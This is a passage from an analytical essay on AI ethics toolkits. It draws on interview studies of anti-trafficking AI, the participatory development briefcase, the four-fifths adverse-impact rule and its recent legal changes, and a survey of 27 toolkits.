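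Generalists seem to have the stronger case on whether moral patterns exist. Critics of toolkits can accept this, because a principle may be true but of little use to someone making a decision. The standard example is "buy low and sell high", which explains what success on the stock market is but doesn't help anyone choose a share. Richard Holton, who defends a moderate form of particularism, suggests that a principle such as "lying is wrong" contains a hidden clause, "and that's it", meaning that nothing else about the case overrides the principle. Someone applying the principle still has to examine the case to find out whether anything does. Even Dancy allows that principles can remind people how a feature may matter, which is roughly what DrivenData wants its checklist to do.

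### A phone number in several advertisements

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems intended to combat human trafficking. Most studies of ethics work have been about commercial technology companies, where the profit motive can explain why people fall short of their principles. Do-Ngoc and Carmel wanted to know why people who work against trafficking still disagree about what acting responsibly requires, even though they largely share a moral purpose.

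Some of these systems search online escort advertisements for signs of trafficking. Earlier research cited by Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that these signs also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Signs of forced labour likewise turn up in ordinary job advertisements for migrants.

The sign might be a phone number shared by several women's advertisements. If 50 advertisements out of 1,000 involve trafficking, and 60% of those 50 share a number, as do 20% of the other 950, a search will flag 30 advertisements that involve trafficking and 190 that do not. Sending the police after all 220 might rescue some victims, but it would also put many consenting sex workers under surveillance. Better software might improve the proportions, but someone would still have to decide how many women it is acceptable to investigate by mistake to find one victim.

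The people quoted in the study describe how they treat personal data and what they worry about. This gives some idea of how they would approach the 220 advertisements, though none of them judges one.

| Person interviewed | Main worry | What the person does with data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, who has a background in law enforcement | Failing to find hidden victims | Links visa, travel, address and financial records to find unusual patterns |
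| E, who develops investigative technology at a private company | Failing to find hidden victims | Combines open and closed sources, and treats privacy mainly as a duty to protect the data E holds |
| H, who works on compliance technology for companies | Legal, financial and reputational risk to firms | Sorts supply chains into low, medium and high risk |
| N, who works for a non-profit that supports survivors | Exposing a user to an abuser | Runs a chatbot that has no user accounts and collects no IP addresses |

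A and E would probably want to match the shared number with other records as soon as possible. N would be more likely to ask who else might see the result. N's organisation assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so it gave its chatbot a quick-exit button and made it reset after two hours of inactivity. E finds victims by tracing people, but N fears that an abuser could find them the same way. H's system rates suppliers, so a suspicious advertisement would matter to H mainly if it came from a firm that recruits workers for one of them. H acknowledged that companies respond mainly to pressure from investors.

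All four could truthfully answer yes if a checklist asked whether they had considered privacy and harm.

Their jobs do not explain everything. K, a researcher who builds tools for police and border agencies, agreed that linking personal data helps investigators, but thought that identifying individuals put a system in "a completely different category" of risk. K accepted that investigators would achieve less as a result, but thought human rights justified this. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that K's academic training and experience of more than one profession made it easier for K to question the usual approach. When they asked A whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, A replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". They interpret this as a sign that A's professional outlook offered no ready way to think about the problem. They may be right, but one evasive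 answer is weak evidence, and A may just have been wary of the question.

Writers on responsible AI often describe a "gap" between principle and practice. Do-Ngoc and Carmel object that this suggests a finished principle that people then fail to carry out. In their interviews, people worked out what a principle such as privacy required while dealing with particular data, users and technical problems. A concern could also disappear at several points:

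- Nobody notices it, as may have happened with A and profiling.
- Somebody notices it and decides that something else matters more, as E did with privacy.
- Somebody considers it important but lacks the time, money or authority to act, or passes it on. L, a software engineer, held that the ethics of a tool are the responsibility of whoever applies it.
- A team builds it into the system in a narrower form, or the system never comes into use.

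These call for different remedies. Ethics training might have helped A, but it would not help someone who already knows what to do and has no budget for it. The authors are persuasive on this point. They are less persuasive if they mean that the word "gap" is always misleading, since a person who knows what a principle requires and cannot afford to do it does face a gap. They also relied on what people said about their work and did not observe anyone doing it.

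They think that a checklist alone may be too rigid for decisions of this kind, partly because a reviewer can't easily see what a team chose not to collect, such as the IP addresses of N's users. They propose that teams write down the concerns they raised and the alternatives they rejected. This would be another document to fill in, but it would have more room for local details.

### Whose experience counts

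What seems to be local knowledge can be prejudice. A bank manager who is certain that people from a particular street do not repay their loans will turn them all away, and so even after thirty years will have no evidence of whether they would have repaid.

Another of Garfinkel's experiments, which Suchman describes, gives reason for caution about trusting people to interpret a situation well. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found sensible advice in the answers, and when two answers conflicted, some decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime and changed his mind. The ability to make sense of particular circumstances, which Suchman found missing from the photocopier, can also lead people to find sense where there is none. An investigator reading through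 220 advertisements might do the same.

Stories about intuition can also mislead. In *The Aestheticising Vice*, a review of *Seeing Like a State*, Seabright reports that when he tells people about a successful vineyard, hardly anyone expects textbook knowledge to win in the end. He says we enjoy stories in which it fails, but forget that preference when our children fall ill or we have to board an aeroplane. There is also evidence that simple written rules do better than experienced experts at some tasks.

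Scott partly answers this by explaining what makes practical knowledge reliable. Long before vaccination, people in India, China and elsewhere protected themselves against smallpox by infecting healthy people with matter from a mild case. This killed 1 to 3% of those treated, whereas an epidemic killed one or two in every six. Nobody knew why the method worked, but many people were experimenting, they badly needed a cure, and they could see who survived the next epidemic. Peasants were similarly careful observers because they had to live on the results of their own decisions.

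Engineers at a bank quickly learn how their own company works: which manager will delay a launch, what the lawyers object to, how to get an extra week for testing. This is metis, and a team needs it to get anything changed. But if the model wrongly refuses someone a loan, the engineer does not lose the money or meet the applicant, and will probably never know that it was a mistake. An engineer may therefore work at the bank for ten years and learn very little about what being refused a loan is like.

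Several of the people Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed recognised this problem. Interviewee F, who had worked for charities before becoming a developer, said that developers know only the technical side and that charities' knowledge reaches them through many layers of people. Interviewee B, a computing researcher, admitted that the team were not experts in the field and said that meeting real users could quickly change the direction of the work. Charities can also be remote from the people they serve. Interviewee I, who advises charities, said that the customer of a non-profit project is the donor.

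In the case of the shared phone number, sex workers may have the relevant experience. They might know that colleagues often share a phone so that one of them can screen clients for the others, or that in their city a shared number usually means a controlling boss. An investigator might know neither. Scott concedes that metis is "not democratically distributed", since guilds, some classes and men in general have often kept such knowledge to themselves. In a technology company, the knowledge that gets into the product comes mostly from employees.

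The people closest to a problem are not always right. B's team considered whether a tool for screening workers should take photographs, to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the researchers, who were further from the daily work, decided against photographs because they could put the workers at too much risk. Affected people also do not all want the same thing. A survivor of trafficking and a woman who chose sex work may disagree about what to do with a shared number, but Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed neither survivors nor other affected people, so their study provides no direct evidence of their views.

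The critics' first premise is therefore right about D.2, which nobody can answer well without knowing the setting. But the team filling in the checklist sometimes knows as little as the toolkit's author about the people its product will affect. An item requiring the team to visit those people and ask them would then add local knowledge, provided that somebody pays for the visit. D, a researcher building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with its intended users. The fellowship that funded the work provided no money, contacts or mandate for this, and the prototype remained unfinished.

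## Decontextualisation: how a practice is made portable

In 1994 the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme put their names on a briefcase of games, cards and pictures. Development workers were meant to carry it from village to village and use it to involve residents in planning their own development. Its makers wanted above all to respect local knowledge, so the briefcase is a good test of the critics' second premise, that an artifact made to travel must drop much of the local knowledge a practice depends on.

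### The briefcase

Kelty's essay *The Participatory Development Toolkit*, in the scholarly magazine Limn, describes a toolkit of 221 activity cards, 65 pictures, 11 charts and a guidebook, in a case measuring 26 by 33 by 10 centimetres. Two development professionals, Lyra Srinivasan and Deepa Narayan, were the toolkit's main authors. They sorted the material into 25 folders, each for a different purpose. Many activities pair pictures of a dirty, poor or violent present with pictures of a better future, to start a discussion of what people want and how they might get it.

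Participatory development arose in opposition to projects that experts designed far away and applied in the same form everywhere. Its supporters held that every village has its own problems, which the residents should diagnose themselves. Kelty sees a conundrum in packing this idea into a case, and calls the toolkit "a device for decontextualizing". The toolkit's makers took what had worked in particular places, partly formalised it, and put it in a case that someone could carry to the next place.

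Suppose a facilitator led a good discussion about a broken water pump. She knew who owned the land under the pump, which families were not speaking to each other, and that the women would say more if the headman left. A card with a picture of a pump and an instruction to discuss it leaves out this local knowledge. The knowledge would also be different in the next village, where the person who has to leave might be the schoolteacher.

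Srinivasan and Narayan warned users not to rely on the kit alone and not to use its games and pictures without adapting them. They told users not to treat the activities as a way of extracting information, and to be ready to give up control of the kit to the participants. They even wrote that the kit was not essential.

Such warnings make sense only if the person using the briefcase is skilled. Kelty traces this expectation to Robert Chambers, a former colonial administrator in Kenya who became the best-known advocate of participatory development in the 1980s. Chambers thought development professionals failed to see rural poverty because they made short tours and kept to paved roads. He recommended simple methods, such as walking through a village and talking to people, but he also expected professionals to work on themselves until they could see what was in front of them. The facilitator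 has to bring this changed attitude because the briefcase can hold only the methods.

Another ancestor was Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who used pictures and games to help poor people analyse their own oppression. His aims were Marxist, and Kelty thinks the kit risks making them look like an exercise in project management. The development scholar Frances Cleaver went further in a 2001 essay collection that called participation a new tyranny. She charged that organisations had turned it into "a managerial exercise based on 'toolboxes' of procedures and techniques", and that people now talked about solving problems rather than about class. Critics at the time also complained that some villagers had become professional participants, and that nobody had clearly shown that participatory projects reduced poverty more than other projects did.

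Cleaver regrets the loss of a political purpose, which is different from local detail. A card with a question about who owns the land would fit in the briefcase as easily as a card about latrines, and would work in thousands of villages. If such questions disappeared, the more likely reason is that large agencies and the governments they work with found them awkward. Portability does not explain the loss, and a less portable kit from the same agencies might have left them out too.

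Kelty also found it unclear how often anyone used the briefcase itself, though its games appear in other World Bank manuals. His essay is strong evidence of what the makers had to leave to the user. But it contains no observations of facilitators using the briefcase in a village, so it cannot show how much of the missing knowledge good facilitators supplied.

### What a kit assumes about its user

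The media scholar Shannon Mattern has written about the history of the toolkit as a form, including do-it-yourself kits and first aid boxes. According to Wong and colleagues, she argues that a toolkit's design conveys claims about the world. It constructs an imagined user, implies that some kinds of knowledge matter more than others, and suggests how things ought to be. A kit can also give the impression that it contains everything needed to solve a problem.

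Assumptions about a tool's user can be harmless. The maker of a first aid box assumes that the user has no medical training, needs to treat a small injury, and can go to a hospital for anything worse. That describes nearly everyone who opens one. The Deon checklist assumes a user who types commands and keeps a project folder. A nurse or a loan applicant has no project folder, so the format largely determines who will do the ethical work before anyone reads the questions.

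Wong and colleagues, who surveyed 27 AI ethics toolkits, draw on Charles Goodwin's idea of professional vision, the way members of an occupation learn to see things alike. In American policing, one of Goodwin's cases, officers learn to see a person as a suspect against whom they may use force. Data scientists may similarly learn from fairness software to look for groups, rates and gaps between rates. That will help them find a lending model that turns down too many reliable borrowers from one group, but it will not help them notice that the bank's refusal letters are impossible to understand.

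### The portability trap

The briefcase resembled an algorithm in the older sense of a recipe, and its results depended on the skill of the person using it. Software depends much less on the user's skill. A data scientist can run a fairness test on a file of decisions without knowing what the decisions were about.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, named five mistakes that computer scientists make when they treat fairness as a property of software alone:

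- The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that determines the result, such as a judge who may ignore a computer's risk score.
- The portability trap is to reuse a solution designed for one social setting in another, where it may mislead people or harm them.
- The formalism trap is to take a mathematical definition for the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and which people dispute.
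- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- The solutionism trap is to forget that the best answer may involve no technology.

The portability trap is hard to avoid because programmers have good reasons to want portable code. They learn to write a function once and reuse it, which saves work and reduces errors. A typical fairness function needs only two columns of data, one giving each person's group and one giving the decision as a 1 or a 0. The 1 can stand for a job, a loan or release on bail. The function works for all of them because nothing in it depends on what the 1 means, so it also cannot detect when someone applies it to a case where it makes no sense.

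The two columns decontextualise the practice more completely than a written checklist does, because nothing in them prompts readers to think about their own setting. A checklist can do this with words like "affected".

### Objects that people can read in different ways

Some objects can be used in different places because the people using them do not have to agree about them. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum at Berkeley, California, in the early twentieth century. Its director wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution. The amateur collectors who supplied him wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They worked together through what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all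 of them to recognise as the same thing.

Maps of California were one such object. The amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' showed ecological zones, but both used the same outline of the state. Each group could fill in the outline with what it knew and still talk to the other about a particular valley.

Question D.2 of the Deon checklist, about testing for fairness across affected groups, has some of the flexibility of a boundary object. A hospital can apply "affected groups" to its patients and a lender to its applicants. But a boundary object works only while each group keeps its own detailed version as well as the shared outline, and a hospital team that writes "yes" and throws away its notes keeps only the outline.

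Star and Griesemer also counted standardised forms as boundary objects. The museum had collectors record their finds in a uniform way, which removed local uncertainties from the record and let the director compare specimens from people he had never met. Boundary objects and standardised artifacts therefore differ in degree. The more freely people can interpret an object, the less anyone can learn by comparing their answers. Makers who want both free interpretation and comparable answers have to choose how much of each to give up, and developers of fairness software usually give up free interpretation.

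### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths (0.8) threshold widely used in fairness software comes from American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, an employer works out the share of applicants it selects from each race, sex or ethnic group and divides each share by the highest one. If the result for a group is below 0.8, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure puts that group at a disadvantage.

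An employer that selects 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women has a ratio of 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. AI Fairness 360, a free software package from IBM, calculates the same ratio for any decisions a user gives it, and under IBM's guidance values between 0.8 and 1.25 count as fair. The documentation for Fairlearn, a similar package that began at Microsoft, includes a warning that people often misapply the rule.

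| Applicants of each sex | Men and women selected | Ratio | Four-fifths test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 600 and 450 | 0.75 | Fails |
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 0.67 | Fails |
| 10 | 6 and 5 | 0.83 | Passes |
| 1,000 | 980 and 960 | 0.98 | Passes |

With ten applicants of each sex, selecting one more woman turns a fail into a pass. The ratio doesn't account for sample size, so a small employer can fail by chance. If it tossed a fair coin for each of the 20 applicants, it would be impartial but still fail about 56% of the time. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, it would almost never fail.

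The last row could describe a bank that approves 98% of men and 96% of women for a basic account. The bank passes easily, but it refuses 2% of the men and 4% of the women, so women are twice as likely to go without an account. The ratio of the lower refusal rate to the higher is 0.5. Someone has to decide whether approval or refusal is the outcome that matters, because the calculation can't settle this. Comparing selection rates is reasonable for most jobs, where employers reject most applicants, but much less reasonable for something that nearly everyone gets and can hardly live without.

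The ratio also excludes people who never applied. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, but the job is advertised mainly where men will see it, so 500 men and 100 women apply. If the employer selects half of each group, the ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though the employer hires 250 men and 50 women.

In a current lawsuit over school admissions, whether a policy harmed a group may depend on the comparison used. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, accuse the school district of designing its policy for four selective schools to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The suit failed at first because Asian Americans' share of the places was no smaller than their share of the applicants. Comparing their admissions before and after the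 policy might give a different answer. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether such a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

The legal setting is the largest omission. American law recognises disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that treats everyone alike on paper falls more heavily on one group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids it in some circumstances. A case has three steps:

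1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

The ratio applies only to the first step. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may be acting lawfully, for instance if it tests firefighters on skills they need in a fire. The guidelines give long instructions for studies that would show this. For one kind of study, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) counts 34 essential items of documentation. Programmers could write the fraction as a line of code but could not do the same with the study, so their code left out most of the procedure.

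The guidelines already address some of these problems. They state that a gap smaller than one-fifth may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. These qualifications come right after the threshold in the text, but a program that only compares a ratio with 0.8 leaves them out.

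This suggests a limit to the second premise. The software's developers could easily have restored some of what is missing, for example by printing the sample size and margin of error beside each ratio. But nobody writing a general package can know whether its users will be hiring accountants or closing bank accounts, though a program could at least prompt them to specify which outcome does the harm before it displays a verdict. The premise holds for knowledge that only someone present where the toolkit is used could have. It is weaker as a criticism of toolkits in general, since some leave out more than portability requires.

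### When the law changes and the code does not

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). According to Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan on 4 June 2026 that gives such claims as little priority as possible.

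Five days later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government, declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that disparate impact should create liability only where it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that tests and background checks are presumably related to the job. The 25-page opinion does not mention the four-fifths threshold.

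Agencies then began to drop the guidelines. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the government's personnel office removed them from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, with little practical effect on private employers. The Labor Department eliminated its copy by a rule effective 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor. By then the EEOC had sent the White House its own proposal to withdraw them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that final action is planned for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027.

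The statute has not changed. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) points out that employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII and state and local laws. Even the federal government was not quite consistent. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that fifteen days after the Justice Department's opinion, another office renewed the EEOC's authority to require records under the guidelines until June 2029.

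Burrows, a former EEOC chair, regards disparate impact as one of the few existing legal tools for dealing with automated hiring. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can explain. A rule that covers only intentional discrimination will have trouble with such cases. The Office of Legal Counsel raises the serious objection that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself illegal discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping the results.

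None of these events changed the fairness software. A copy that an employer installed in 2024 will still fail a ratio of 0.75, and the employer may still think 0.8 is the legal threshold. But the sensible response to a fail has changed. A federal investigation is now much less likely, though a rejected applicant can still sue. Employers would be unwise to stop measuring, because a large gap they cannot explain can also serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes. The most dangerous response may be to adjust the decisions by group until the ratio reaches 0.8, even though this looks like the most helpful option in a program. The New Haven case made that risky well before 2025.

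The threshold never had this legal meaning for a lender in Kenya or a hospital in Portugal. Even in the United States, it was written for employment, and different laws cover a bank's loan decisions. Next to the 0.8, a toolkit maker could record the country it comes from, the type of decision it was written for, and the date someone last checked it. A user in 2027 would at least know to ask a lawyer whether the number still applies.

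## What 27 AI ethics toolkits ask for and leave out

Developers of fairness software left out more than they had to in order to make it portable, but fairness software is only one kind of toolkit. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong and colleagues examined 27 AI ethics toolkits of many kinds and compared what the makers ask people to do with the help they give them to do it.

### Choosing and reading the toolkits

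In May and June 2021, the researchers looked for toolkits by following references in recent research papers and by searching Google as a practitioner might, with phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit" and "values design toolkit". They found 57 candidates and dropped 30. Nine of these were for classrooms or did not concern AI, and seven seemed to have few users. Most of the others were essays, research papers, training courses or services behind a paywall, and one was not in English. The researchers could not measure use directly, so they relied on signs such as search rankings, contributions to a toolkit's code and whether practitioners included it in their lists of resources.

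Technology companies made 16 of the 27 toolkits in the sample, and universities and non-profit groups each helped make six. Eleven toolkits were open-source code, while only two contained checklists, one of them Deon. The most common intended users were developers and data scientists, and only one toolkit was for community groups. According to the paper's appendix, Microsoft or its researchers helped make seven of the toolkits, and Madaio, a co-author of the paper, worked for Microsoft Research. The authors chose the sample for variety, so these proportions can't be generalised to all toolkits.

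They first recorded each toolkit's makers, audience and goals. Then each of the three read a third of the toolkits closely, looking for passages that answered four questions:

- What language do the makers use for values and ethics?
- Whom do they describe as users, and whom else do they mention?
- What work would someone have to do to follow the guidance?
- What do they write about the organisation where that person works?

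The authors copied these passages onto sticky notes on a shared online whiteboard and grouped them into themes. This is a reasonable way to find out which ideas the toolkits contain. But only one author read each toolkit closely, and the paper mostly reports that "many" or "few" toolkits had a feature, without giving a number.

### Harm, risk and opportunity

The makers gave different reasons for using a toolkit. Fairlearn's developers define unfairness by the harm it does to people, whatever its cause. A centre at Johns Hopkins University worked with the city of San Francisco and others to make the Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, which they call "a risk management framework for governments (and other people too!)". The company integrate.ai wrote about showing business leaders "why fairness and transparency are good for business".

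A company's reason for addressing an ethical problem can affect what it does. Suppose a bank's model turns down 150 of every 1,000 reliable borrowers in one group and 50 of every 1,000 in another. Those borrowers suffer the same harm whether or not they learn why the bank refused them. But the risk to the bank depends largely on whether they find out, because people who suspect nothing will not sue or call a journalist. A risk manager could so rank this problem below a much smaller one that customers notice. Wong and colleagues accept that describing ethical problems as risks can give ethics work access to a company's existing budgets and procedures, but they worry that the company's interests will then determine which ethical concerns count.

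Hardly any of the makers discussed moral philosophy, though Kat Zhou, a technology worker, briefly introduces duty-based and results-based ethics in her Design Ethically toolkit. Others relied on outside authorities. Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit draws on United Nations human rights principles. The makers of Audit AI, a program for finding discriminatory patterns in data and predictions, cite the federal hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. An employee can cite such authorities to persuade colleagues who already accept them.

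Some toolkit makers wrote as though ethics worked the same way everywhere. *AI & Ethics* (2019), which presents a deck of cards from the design firm IDEO with four principles and ten activities, warns of unintended consequences at "unprecedented scale and speed". This warning may prompt a team to think about people far away, but Wong and colleagues object that talk of global ethics also suggests that a value such as fairness means the same thing to all those people. That suggestion contradicts the critics' first premise.

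### Who does the work

Most of the toolkits seem to be meant for engineers. Google's What-If Tool, LinkedIn's Fairness Toolkit and Amazon's SageMaker Clarify all fit into software that people use to build models. Clarify, for example, measures bias during data collection, during training and after deployment. People who cannot program will have trouble using these tools, even if they know a lot about the people the model affects.

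The makers of Fairlearn and of a Microsoft activity called Community Jury describe fairness as a sociotechnical problem, meaning that it depends on people and institutions as well as software. Wong and colleagues found that toolkit makers across the sample acknowledged the social side of ethics but mostly supported technical work.

Part of the mismatch is easy to excuse because software has limits. It is better for developers to admit those limits, as IBM's team did when it wrote that the measures in AI Fairness 360 "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". According to the documentation for Aequitas, an auditing tool from the University of Chicago, the tool's report "will evaluate the current model as fair" if every fairness metric comes out fair. This is harder to defend, because a landlord could get that verdict for a model that predicts which tenants are too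 poor to fight an eviction, if it made errors at the same rate for each group.

Wong and colleagues call this attitude solutionism, the belief that the right tool or process can solve an ethical problem. They also find it in toolkits that contain no code. A toolkit maker who offers a discussion exercise that fits into a company's existing process implies that the process needs nothing more. If a lender earns most of its profit from late fees, a discussion among its data scientists is unlikely to change that.

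### Advice without instructions

Many toolkit makers advise their users to involve other people, including those the system might harm. Wong and colleagues found very little guidance in the toolkits on how to do this.

| Toolkit | Advice | What the user still has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms Modeling (Microsoft) | "seek more information from stakeholders that you identified as potentially experiencing harm" | How to find these people, and why they should help |
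| Community Jury (Microsoft) | "bring on a neutral user researcher to ensure everyone is heard" | Whether a researcher whom the company pays can be neutral |
| Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit (Johns Hopkins and others) | Make community engagement "people-centered, partnerships-driven, and power-aware" | How to become aware of power, and what to do about it |
| AI Ethics Cards (IDEO) | Team members "should be empowered to trust their instincts and raise this Pause flag" | Who gives them this power, and what to do if a manager ignores the flag |

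Even when Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit recommends a group exercise, it lists only people who build the technology, such as developers, designers and business decision-makers, and leaves out the people the technology might harm.

Toolkit makers also tended to assume that reflecting on a problem or discussing it will change the product. Deon's creators want to remind "the developers that have influence over how data science gets done", but a developer may have much less influence than the manager who set the launch date. IDEO's cards encourage users to speak up because a colleague is probably having similar thoughts. Someone whose colleagues all disagree needs other help, such as a way to raise the concern outside the team.

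Of the 27 toolkits, only Design Ethically offered resources for workplace organising, through which employees can jointly put pressure on an employer. An employer has an obvious reason not to publish advice on organising a walkout, and Zhou, who made Design Ethically, was the only individual technology worker among the toolkits' makers.

The need to make toolkits portable cannot explain most of these omissions. General methods for recruiting people, paying them for their time and running a meeting in which they feel able to object would be useful almost anywhere, even though no toolkit maker could know which tenants' association a team in Leeds should call. User researchers already learn these methods from books. The paper therefore gives the critics' second premise less support than its title suggests. Much of what the toolkits lack is general knowledge that their makers left out for reasons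 other than portability, such as their own training, their employer's interests or the wish to keep a toolkit short.

### Two kinds of seeing

The word "seeing" in the paper's title refers to two ideas. One is Scott's legibility, which toolkit makers achieve by simplifying a practice until many teams can follow it. The other is Goodwin's professional vision, the trained way of looking that members of an occupation share.

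A way of seeing that people learn at work can make them more observant or lead them badly astray. Goodwin's 1994 article on the subject compares archaeologists with police officers. Archaeology students learn to classify soil by holding it against a standard colour chart, which helps them notice differences they would otherwise miss. At the 1992 trial of the Los Angeles officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist, police experts took the jury through a video of the beating and interpreted King's small movements on the ground as signs of aggression.

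For ethics toolkits, the two ideas describe different losses. If a hospital team learns from a nurse that some patients' records are incomplete, fixes the problem and writes "yes" on a checklist, a distant director doesn't get the details, but the team still has them. If the team has learned from its software that fairness means comparing error rates between groups in a database, it may never talk to the nurse. The second loss is worse because even the team doesn't know what is missing.

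Wong and colleagues illustrate this with the sociologist Susan Silbey's work on industrial safety. Silbey observed that companies often ignore slow oil leaks, which exist physically but not "in any organizationally cognizable form". Similarly, practitioners may not recognise a problem as ethical if their toolkit does not cover it. That is plausible, but Wong and colleagues studied documents and did not watch anyone use them. They can show what a toolkit directs attention towards, but not what else its users do, such as whether a data scientist who uses Fairlearn also talks to nurses.

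### Three recommendations

The authors want makers to improve toolkits, not abandon them, and they recommend three changes:

- Support the non-technical side of ethics work, for instance with methods from social research and exercises for mapping the people a system affects.
- Help users work with people who have no technical training, for instance by explaining fairness metrics in terms they can use and asking what fairness means to them.
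- Treat ethics as a task for groups of people acting together. A toolkit could include an exercise for working out who has the power to change a decision, or information about unions and professional networks.

Toolkit makers could follow the first two recommendations without much controversy. After the analysis, Fairlearn's team added material on social science concepts and the abstraction traps described by Selbst and colleagues to its user guide. The third recommendation is a lot to ask of a company, since its own employees could use the advice against it. Unions, universities and non-profit groups are more likely to follow it. The paper also questions whether a toolkit is always the right format, and mentions alternatives such as *A People's Guide to AI*, a workbook that explains AI to activists.

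### A toolkit for questioning officials

One of the 27 toolkits, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, already did much of what the study recommends. It is written for members of the public who want to question a government about its technology. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* describes how Krafft, Young and colleagues developed it in Seattle between March 2019 and March 2020. They worked with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, a Muslim civil rights group and Densho, an organisation that preserves the history of the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans. They also paid three panels of activists to criticise drafts.

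The toolkit has a flowchart for deciding whether a technology makes or supports automated decisions, and a diagram of how the parts of such a system connect. It also has a worksheet for comparing what the vendor and the government claim a system is for with how it could be misused, and a questionnaire for officials and vendors, with questions such as "How are users of the system trained to recognize and resolve errors?"

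The makers considered yes-or-no questions that would lead people to rate a system as low, medium or high risk, but chose open questions so that community groups could hear the answers and reach their own position. For example, they did not tell users to demand a ban on face recognition. The civil rights groups also asked for questions that were tough but answerable, because they cared more about getting information from officials than embarrassing them.

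This is still a standardised artifact, since its questions are the same for a face recognition program and for software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. It suits many settings because it does not include local knowledge. The residents who ask the questions have some of it, and the official has to provide more. Residents also use it to examine their government, which reverses the usual direction of legibility.

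Krafft and colleagues describe their vision as "defiance rather than compliance", but even this toolkit depends on its local setting. Under a Seattle ordinance that campaigners had strengthened in 2017, the city had to list its surveillance technologies, write an impact report on each and hear public comments before the council decided whether to approve it. This gave residents an occasion to ask their questions and some hope of an answer. In a city without such a law, officials can ignore the same questions. The makers also cut back their questions on privacy and data security, partly because Seattle had had policies on these for four years. A group using the toolkit in another city might not notice the gap.

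There is little evidence of how well the toolkit works. In June 2020 the ACLU of Washington held a one-hour online session where members of its coalition applied the toolkit to three technologies, including a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Most found the questionnaire very useful, and two who were working on state campaigns said the toolkit would inform their work. But the participants were experienced allies of the toolkit's makers, who were also in the meeting. Krafft and colleagues do not report that any government changed a decision because of the toolkit.

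### Other analyses

Ayling and Chapman's *Putting AI ethics to work* reached similar conclusions by a different method. They collected 169 documents on AI ethics, kept the 39 that offered practical tools, and compared these with older methods of impact assessment and audit. All 16 of the AI impact assessments used a checklist or questionnaire. Only five of the 16 included a process for public participation, although American law has long required agencies to involve citizens in environmental impact statements. Only five of the 39 tools included external checks, and nearly all the rest relied on companies and agencies to assess themselves.

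Like AI toolkits, environmental assessments are standard procedures used in many different places, but their designers included participation and outside review. This strengthens the case that AI toolkits omit more than they need to.

Keeley Crockett and colleagues, whose work Wong and colleagues cite, analysed 77 toolkits and found that many lacked instructions or training to help people adopt them. If so, toolkit makers often neglect even the technical users they have in mind. In *Playing with Power Tools*, Petterson, Cheng and Chandra (2023) examined design toolkits meant to promote equity and concluded that they are too simple to address the complexities that shape equity in practice.

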